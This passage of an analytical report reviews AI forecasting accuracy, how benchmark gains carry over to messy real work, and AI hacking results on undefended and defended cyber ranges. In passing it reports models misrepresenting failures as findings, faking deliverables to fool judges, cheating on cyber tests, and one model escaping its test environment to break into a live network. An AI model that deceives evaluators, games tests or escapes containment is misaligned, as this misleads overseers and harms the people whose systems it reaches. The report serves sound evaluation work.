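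Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. By that rule, their forecasts were too early, but usually closer than those of most other people, which were too late. The rule covers only the past 18 months, and errors in AGI forecasts may be larger than the few months seen in six-month forecasts.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

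Epoch AI checked whether people who expect AGI soon are better at forecasting benchmarks, which would be a reason to give their dates more weight. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored an average of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected it later averaged +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The second group did slightly better, but if the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

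This is a weak test of the view that AGI is decades away, because hardly anyone in the sample held it. About 90% expected HLMI by 2040, so most of the group with "long" timelines expected it in the 2030s. The result for risk was similar in the 2022 tournament, which had a wider range of opinion. People's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

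People can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who defends long timelines. Erdil expects AGI to arrive late largely because he doubts that high scores mean it is close, so high scores aren't evidence against his forecast. One possible reason for doubt is that the tasks in RE-Bench, an AI research benchmark, give quick, clean feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

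Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks its results mostly fit this description. The exception is revenue, because customers paid for AI much sooner than even the enthusiastic forecasters in its sample expected. GDP and employment fit the description better. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on either by now, and there have been none.

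The forecasting record is a reason to give less weight to late dates that rested on doubts about near-term AI capabilities. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the tournament's superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for a single AI that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours of play or less. The AI experts' median was 2046. Both groups stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT was released.

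The superforecasters' longer-range answers were also hard to reconcile. They gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey a few months later, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the economy as much. The definitions differ, but the second survey allowed 20 more years. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions with short deadlines, and they have no comparable record on AI.

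### Questions that would separate the camps

The ratio of the probabilities that two forecasters gave an outcome measures how strongly that outcome favours one over the other. On the four AI results in the tournament, the experts' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give decisive evidence in favour of the experts, at about 65 to 1. But progress in language models drove all four results, so together they are perhaps little stronger as evidence than one of them alone.

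A useful record therefore needs questions on which the camps disagree substantially, and whose answers don't all depend on one surprise. Suppose one camp gives 60% to each of a series of independent events and another gives 40%. Each outcome shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, towards the first camp if the event happens and towards the second if it doesn't. If the first camp's probabilities are right, it will take nearly 40 questions to build up odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. If the camps instead give 80% and 20%, about four questions are enough.

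Questions about benchmark scores are poor by this standard. Better questions would be about the obstacles each camp sees between a high score and AGI, such as whether an AI can learn an unfamiliar office job within six months, or whether companies replace staff in fields where nobody can check the work quickly. Erdil and Kokotajlo have already given forecasts on one good question, whether there will be a software-only singularity within three years. Erdil puts the probability at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. If it happens, the odds shift towards Kokotajlo's view by a factor of at least 2.5, and if it doesn't, they shift towards Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6.

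Questions about AGI itself can be a weak test of forecasting accuracy. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five of those experts answered. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09. Four more years without AGI would therefore hardly distinguish the two groups, though it would count much more against someone who had given AGI a 90% chance by then.

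The Forecasting Research Institute intends to identify LEAP panellists who are accurate on near-term questions and see what else they believe. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions one candidate question, on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Todd puts the best score on the benchmark at 53% by the end of 2025, so those superforecasters will probably prove right. But the 2022 tournament suggests that accurate forecasters may disagree about the long run as much as everyone else.

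Forecasts can be checked for accuracy only if people commit to them beforehand. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. He complains that sceptics now say nobody ever doubted it and name something else that AI hasn't done yet. Hardly any of them attached a probability or a date to the original remark, so nobody can tell how wrong they were.

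## Whether gains on set tasks carry over to messy work

Most of the forecasts that proved too cautious were about work that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming. AI does much worse when a client, an editor or a manager decides whether the result is good enough. It is improving at that kind of work too, but it is unclear whether as quickly. If it lags by a fixed amount, AGI would only be delayed, but if the lag keeps growing, AGI could be put off for decades.

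### Why checkable tasks are easier

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in Lean, so the proof either passes or fails. Code that comes with tests is almost as easy to check. When developers train a model on such problems, the model attempts each one many times, a program marks the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Nobody has to read the answers, so a company can use millions of them. The same program can then score the finished model, which is one reason why so many benchmarks consist of mathematics and code.

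A patch (a proposed change to a program) can pass every test and still ignore the project's conventions or break something that no test covers. No program can test an advertisement or a floor plan the way it can test a patch. Companies can pay people to judge such work, but people are slow and often disagree, so the model gets fewer and less consistent corrections.

Tests can also be too strict, as some in SWE-bench Verified were. OpenAI points out that programmers on open-source projects write tests to check one particular change, not to accept every correct way of making it.

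### Messier tasks in METR's collection

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced its time horizon measure, METR rated tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working and whether a mistake could be impossible to undo. AI agents succeeded less often on the messier tasks than the tasks' length would suggest. But success rates had risen about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half.

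This suggests that the lag on messier tasks stays the same size, but the tasks covered only a narrow range. None scored above eight out of 16 for messiness, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

In a later study of software repair, METR (2026) paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. All but a few of these patches had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted, and they didn't know which patches came from people.

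The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how noisy such judgements are. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated ones. About half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. The maintainers rejected some for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

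The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true difference could be zero. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap grew in two of the three projects, Sphinx and pytest, but seemed to shrink in the third, scikit-learn.

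The comparison also put the AI at a disadvantage, because the models got only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR does not seem to have repeated the study with later ones. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the program library SwiftTerm, estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that AI plays some part in 80% of the patches people now send. He says that over the past year, AI fixes went from "flat-out wrong" or superficial to roughly right. This is one person's experience, but it covers the period that METR's data miss.

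### Trials with developers

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 measured working time instead of code quality. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The best models at the time could solve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a good benchmark score did not guarantee that a model would save developers time.

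METR began the follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but did not trust the modest speed-ups it found because so many developers refused to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report two other problems in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not measure time reliably when developers ran several agents at once.

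Refusals to take part can distort the result a great deal. Suppose AI saves five developers 50% of their time and another five 5%. The average saving is 27.5%. If four of the first five refuse to take part, the average among the remaining six is 12.5%, less than half the true figure. METR can't correct for this without knowing how much time AI saves the people who refused.

On 12 June 2026, an American export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and for two and a half weeks developers who had been using it mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises a study of this period by Yining Hua of Harvard. The downgrade barely changed how many patches developers got accepted. Five model upgrades during 2026 also had no reliable effect, but starting to use a coding agent at all made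 a much larger difference.

This is compatible with METR's pilot, in which Fable 5 gave a 1.8-fold gain over Opus 4.6 at speeding up a training script, because the pilot used an older model for comparison and set one task with a measurable result. Outside such a test, a developer who writes code faster may still have to wait for a reviewer. The number of accepted patches also doesn't measure how difficult or useful they were, and developers may have postponed their hardest work until Fable 5 returned. Hua's result is therefore good evidence that a better model doesn't immediately produce more finished work, but weak evidence about what the model can do.

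### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, that together took professionals more than 6,000 hours. The AI gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's version, and the index is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good.

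The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. It had reached 15.8% by the latest results in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| Model | Share of projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Decoder and other outlets give an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that this figure covered only 218 projects because the export controls had interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed all of the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

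Some of the improvement came from changes to the test. The Center for AI Safety added a second AI agent that criticises the work until it accepts it or the budget runs out. It also raised theschedule of spending to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models. These choices make sense for measuring what AI can do now, but they make the index less suitable for measuring how fast the models themselves are improving.

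The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge, which it adjusted until the average verdict on four older models matched that of the humans. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the human figure, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice the human figure. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI is still poor at using 3D software. Training a model with this judge would probably have taught it to produce more convincing fakes.

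Even these projects are tidier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. A freelancer normally has to find out what the client wants, but these projects came with complete instructions.

Epoch AI came closer to a real workplace by testing AI on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for employees. Yet an editor would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

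The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens (the units of text a model produces), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026) reports that none of them met the standard either. But the models are improving. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

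### Text-based tasks across the economy

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives a much more favourable picture. The researchers took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, and kept only those that involve text and on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. For each task they wrote one or two concrete examples and had five of 41 models respond. People with experience of the job then rated the responses from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. A score of 7 meant that the manager could use the response unchanged.

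The models reached 7 or more in 60% of cases, 8 (as good as an average worker) in 49.7%, and 9 (better than an average worker) in 27%. Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks that involve text.

Longer tasks were hardly any harder. If *m* is the number of minutes a person needs, the fitted curve for all the models together is

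log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(*m*)

The paper doesn't state the unit here, but using minutes reproduces its averages. The formula gives a success rate of 62% on 1.5-hour tasks and 56% on 15-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide because, as models get better, their success rates rise together on tasks of all lengths. In a crashing wave, models would instead go quickly from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding.

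Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues also express this improvement as a time horizon, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate, which doubled every 2.7 months. The horizon grew this quickly because success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. A tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, while going from 60% to 70% raises them by 0.44, so the new models could do tasks about 43 times as long at the old success rate. That is more than five doublings in 15 months, although workers would only have noticed failures on 90-minute tasks falling from four in ten to three in ten.

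If this pace continues, models will succeed at 88–97% of such tasks by 2030. That forecast goes well beyond the data, and even the 60% figure needs careful interpretation. The written examples already contained the necessary background, and the raters read the responses without having to use them. METR's maintainers and the Remote Labor Index's judges examined finished code and files closely. The gap between 60% and 15.8% probably reflects both how thoroughly people checked the work and what kind of work it was.

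### Reliability on easy questions

Many jobs require a worker to be right nearly every time, and a single attempt can't show whether a model is that reliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each an original and three close variants.

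The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, their average fell to 86%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. All five could answer at least one question in every family, so they had the necessary skill but didn't use it consistently.

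A 3% error rate is enough to cause a drop of about this size, since four independent answers would all be right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed on it, so the 3% rate doesn't apply to easy questions in general. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. An AI that reads contracts may therefore be much more reliable than one that inspects photographs.

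### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord proposed a simple way to connect reliability with the length of a task. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves over each equal stretch, like the amount left of a radioactive substance. If *T* is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

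*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

To find the longest task the agent can do with success rate *p*, set *S*(*t*) equal to *p* and solve for *t*:

*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*p*)

With *T* at 16 hours, the limit of what METR could measure reliably in May 2026, the formula gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
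| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

An employer who needs 99% reliability can therefore hand over only tasks about a seventieth as long as the headline figure suggests. If the 99% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about 22 months to grow from 14 minutes to 16 hours.

The formula is a fair first approximation for software tasks, where success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't capture how much success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the formula gives it a 55% chance on any two-hour task. It should therefore have succeeded in all six of METR's attempts on about 3% of such tasks and failed in all six on about 1%. The actual shares were each about a third. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore came from tasks it couldn't do at all, and only some from chance errors.

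This kind of variation makes the success curve flatter than Ord's, which shortens the horizon at high reliability. In November 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. From that, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. So the five hours in the table is more likely too long than too short.

Outside software, the formula that assumes a constant failure rate doesn't hold. In the MIT data, a model with 62% success at an hour and a half would succeed less than 1% of the time at 15 hours if its failure rate were constant (0.62¹⁰), but the fitted curve gives 56%. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as tasks get longer and may rise slightly. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't suit this work. Current AI can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but it can make some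 digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The cause of failure affects what users can do about it. If an agent fails at random half the time on any task, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success, which is useful if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. If it always fails on the same half of the tasks, repeating them is useless, but users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

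### Recovering from mistakes

Ord's formula counts only the mistakes that an agent fails to repair. Suppose that an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours repairs half of its mistakes. If it learned to repair 90% of them, the rate of unrepaired mistakes would fall to a fifth of its earlier level, and every horizon would become five times as long. The 50% horizon would be 80 hours and the 99% horizon 70 minutes, even though the agent made as many mistakes as before.

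Recovery can also change how the risk of failure grows with task length. An agent that checks all its work at the end may catch early mistakes as easily as late ones, so a long task need not be much riskier than a short one. But some mistakes become harder to repair the longer they go unnoticed, because the agent builds more work on top of them. Such mistakes would make long tasks even riskier than the formula implies.

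The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) listed "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" among the things that were still difficult for leading systems. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, perhaps partly because code makes recovery easy, since a failed test alerts the agent to a problem. GPT-6 Astra had no such warning when it set its token limit too low at Epoch AI, and it mistook the resulting failures for a discovery. The lack of a quick check in messy work therefore gives developers less to train on and gives the agent fewer warnings as it works.

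### Whether messy work is catching up

Nearly all the evidence shows that AI is worse at messy work than at set tasks today. It is less clear whether AI is also improving more slowly at messy work. If it is improving at the same rate on both, messy work lags by a fixed time. For example, a type of task with a time horizon one eighth as long is three doublings behind, or about 11 months at the recent pace.

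The odds of success, which gave a better forecast for FrontierMath than percentages did, allow a rough comparison of the trends:

| Test | Change in the best score | Period | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (checkable) | 2% to 40% | 13 months | About 2.6 months |
| Remote Labor Index (human judges) | 2.5% to 15.8% | About 8.5 months | About 3 months |
| MIT, 90-minute tasks (human judges) | 60% to 70% | 15 months | About 2 years |

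The Remote Labor Index supports the view that messy work lags by a fixed amount, since the odds of success on it have grown almost as fast as those on FrontierMath. But the starting score of 2.5% represents only six projects, so a few lucky or unlucky results would noticeably change the measured growth rate, and part of the gain came from bigger budgets and the critic agent. The MIT figure suggests much slower growth, but it covers an earlier period that ended before coding agents became very useful in December 2025.

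Other evidence is just as divided. METR's results from other fields suggest a fixed lag, while Naam's comparison with work at OpenAI suggests a growing one. Two of the sources that suggest a growing gap, Naam's comparison and METR's maintainer result, concern programming, where checkable and messy versions of the same work are easiest to compare. That is a reason to take a growing gap seriously, though the maintainer result is too uncertain to add much support.

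Results that count only finished work can also hide progress. If a job has 20 requirements and a client accepts it only when the AI meets all of them, a model that improves from meeting 10 to 18 still scores zero, though meeting two more would earn it a pass. For this reason, Epoch AI's 65% is compatible with the lack of any acceptable work, and neither result alone shows how far the models still have to go.

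### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct test would be to repeat METR's maintainer study with every major model, using both automated tests and human reviewers on the same patches. The first study covered models released over about 15 months. Doubling that period with the same number of reviews would roughly halve the uncertainty about the trend, to between two and three points a year, which would make a true difference of 9.6 points obvious. The maintainers should also let the AI revise its patches, as they would with a person.

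New trials could randomly assign developers to a stronger or weaker AI model, as METR's pilot did. Few developers would refuse to take part, because nobody would have to give up AI. They should work on their own projects, and researchers should check months later whether the code is still in use, so that the results reflect more than the speed of writing code. Such a trial would measure the value of a better model, but not the total effect of AI.

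For other kinds of work, the Remote Labor Index could keep its human judges and test each new model under two conditions: with a fixed budget and setup, and with the best budget and setup available. Comparing the results would show how much of each gain comes from the model. Researchers could also plant a mistake early in some projects, such as a wrong measurement on a floor plan, and record how often the AI finds and corrects it. This would directly measure recovery from mistakes, which none of these studies does.

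Even the checkable side of the comparison needs new tests, because AI capabilities are "getting harder to measure", as Kinniment and colleagues put it in the title of their November update. But the index already allows one testable prediction, that the best score will pass 50% around February 2027 if its odds keep doubling every three months. If the score is still below 25% by then, the odds will have doubled less than once in seven months, and a growing gap will be much more likely.

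## Whether hacking skill carries over from test ranges to defended networks

AI has come further in hacking than in any other kind of military work. In 2024 the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises, but by late 2026 two of them could take over a well-secured practice network without human help. Nobody has yet shown that a model can do the same when skilled defenders are watching for intruders, as they would be on many of the networks an army wants to attack.

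The tests come from four kinds of setting, each closer to a real operation than the one before:

| Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Isolated puzzles | One weakness, which the solver knows is there |
| Practice networks | Many machines, an unknown layout and a long chain of steps |
| Live networks | Real users, greater scale and damage that nobody can simply reset |
| Defended networks | People or software that notice an intruder and respond |

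### From puzzles to practice networks

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the solver finds and uses a flaw in a system to retrieve hidden text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has a set of expert-level puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

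Real attacks string dozens of such steps together. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) modelled on a small company. Taking full control requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

A month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial equipment, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If all 32 steps in The Last Ones were equally hard, the rise from three successes to six would mean that the risk of failing at each step fell from about 3.7% to 1.6%. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

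The Last Ones was an easy target because nobody was defending it and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Like AISI's other ranges at the time, it also started the attacker inside the network, so it didn't test breaking in from outside.

One or two ranges can't show how well models cope with networks in general. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested leading agents on 1,148 automatically generated ranges that varied in depth, size and how much the agent knew at the start. The agents were much better at the early break-in than at then moving from machine to machine, so long chains of steps seem to be a general obstacle.

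### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It had stronger security controls, and the builders left no deliberate way through, so a model had to find a route that AISI hadn't planned. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

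| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, which matters more for predicting misuse by the public than for judging what the models can do. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a correctly configured range might have been harder. Zero Energy, like the earlier ranges, had no active defenders.

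All 23 successes were on one network, Zero Energy, so they are strong evidence about that network but weaker evidence about others. The models may also have cheated, since in July AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. But the Astra models seem to have real skill, because AISI says they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before.

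Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the company's easy challenges and 39% of its hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, where targets are fully hardened. The score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. SecurityWeek reports that Astra escaped from a browser's protective sandbox and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system. Both sets of results can be right because the targets differed. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems or carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given a general goal. AISI considers its results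 consistent with that rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second ability than for the first.

### A live network and ten professionals

The most careful comparison with people on a live network used much older models. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten paid professionals look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored each valid finding by how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit. Their own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals.

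The study's headline cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, is for a version of ARTEMIS that beat only five of the ten professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional.

Lin and colleagues also reported scores on the Cybench hacking puzzles, which allow a direct check on transfer:

| Agent system and model | Cybench puzzles solved | Score on the live network |
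|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

The median professional would have scored about 59. The first two systems used the same model and did about equally well on the puzzles, but ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as the other on the live network. It kept a task list and notes and could send several agents after different targets at once, which hardly helps with the puzzles. Each system had only one run on the network, so the small difference between the two CyAgent scores could be luck.

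ARTEMIS also had weaknesses that would matter in a longer operation. It reported more false findings than most of the professionals did. The best professionals tended to use a first break-in to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported the flaw and moved on. The defence was also unrealistic, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

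### Project Glasswing and the Mythos evidence

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release in April 2026. It gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing that cost more than $100 million. These flaws are better evidence than puzzles because they are in software that people use, but finding a flaw is only one part of attacking a network.

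The number of repairs has risen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These totals don't show how many of the flaws were found through Glasswing, or how many a weaker model would have found with the same money and staff.

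Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. That shows Anthropic's lead was short, but it doesn't show that the ability was exaggerated, and GPT-5.5 also went on to finish The Last Ones.

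### Intrusions outside the laboratory

AI has also broken into networks whose owners had not agreed to a test. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three cases:

- In autumn 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself.
- In July 2026 a model escaped from its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
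- In August, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country.

Booz Allen Hamilton is a defence contractor that wants the United States to invest more in this field, so its claim that autonomous cyber operations have arrived calls for some caution. Most known cases look less sophisticated than the claim suggests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as exposed passwords.

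In late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had gained speed, scale and persistence. Anthropic reached a similar view after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they orchestrated the AI's work rather than for their technical skill.

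These cases show that AI can break into some live networks, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody publishes a list of failed attempts. Criminals can also choose their victims and will move on if a company is well defended, while an air force that needs one particular radar switched off can't pick an easier target.

### What active defenders change

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran AI attackers on the same practice networks with and without an AI defender:

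| Network | No defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines | Attacker captured every flag | No flags, against the best defensive strategy |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines lost | None lost |
| Company scenario | Full takeover | 45% fewer machines lost, and the attack took three times as long |

Defenders made a large difference. An attacker with a perfect score on an undefended range could achieve anything from a slower, partial success to nothing once defenders were added. Some of the researchers work for companies that supply such ranges or develop AI security tools, and the main model was Claude Opus 4.6, which the Astra models have since overtaken. Stronger models would help both attackers and defenders, so it's unclear which side would gain more.

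Detecting an attacker wasn't enough to stop it. In the company scenario, a smaller AI defender detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. It had failed to replace stolen passwords and had locked itself out. The SAIL-ON agents had a similar problem in Monopoly, where detecting a change often didn't help them cope with it.

Real defenders also work under limits that test ranges leave out. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do. A hospital, for example, can't let software disconnect equipment whenever something looks suspicious.

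The time an attack takes matters much more when defenders are looking for the intruder. Suppose they have a 10% chance each hour of finding and removing it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which took a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, would finish before being removed about 20% of the time (0.9^15.4). GPT-6 Astra, at 42.6 hours, would finish only about 1% of the time. Both models got perfect scores on the undefended range. An attacker can reduce the hourly risk by working more quietly, but that usually takes longer, and Irregular's results suggest that evasion has improved much less than other hacking skills.

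### How far this counts as transfer

Hacking is a good example of AI's gains spreading beyond the tasks developers had in mind. AISI thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working autonomously, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons from eight months to 4.7, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend.

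But programming and hacking are closely related. An attack on software often works or fails within seconds, and the attacker can practise on a copy as many times as necessary. Lindsay lists plentiful examples and clear feedback among the conditions that suit machine learning, so AI's success at hacking fits his account well. That success is much weaker evidence against Hunter and Bowen, whose argument is about military command.

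Defenders take away some of this feedback. If an intruder still has access after a week, the defenders may have missed it, or they may be watching to find out what it wants. They can also plant false information for it to steal. An AI trained on undefended ranges would have had little practice telling these situations apart.

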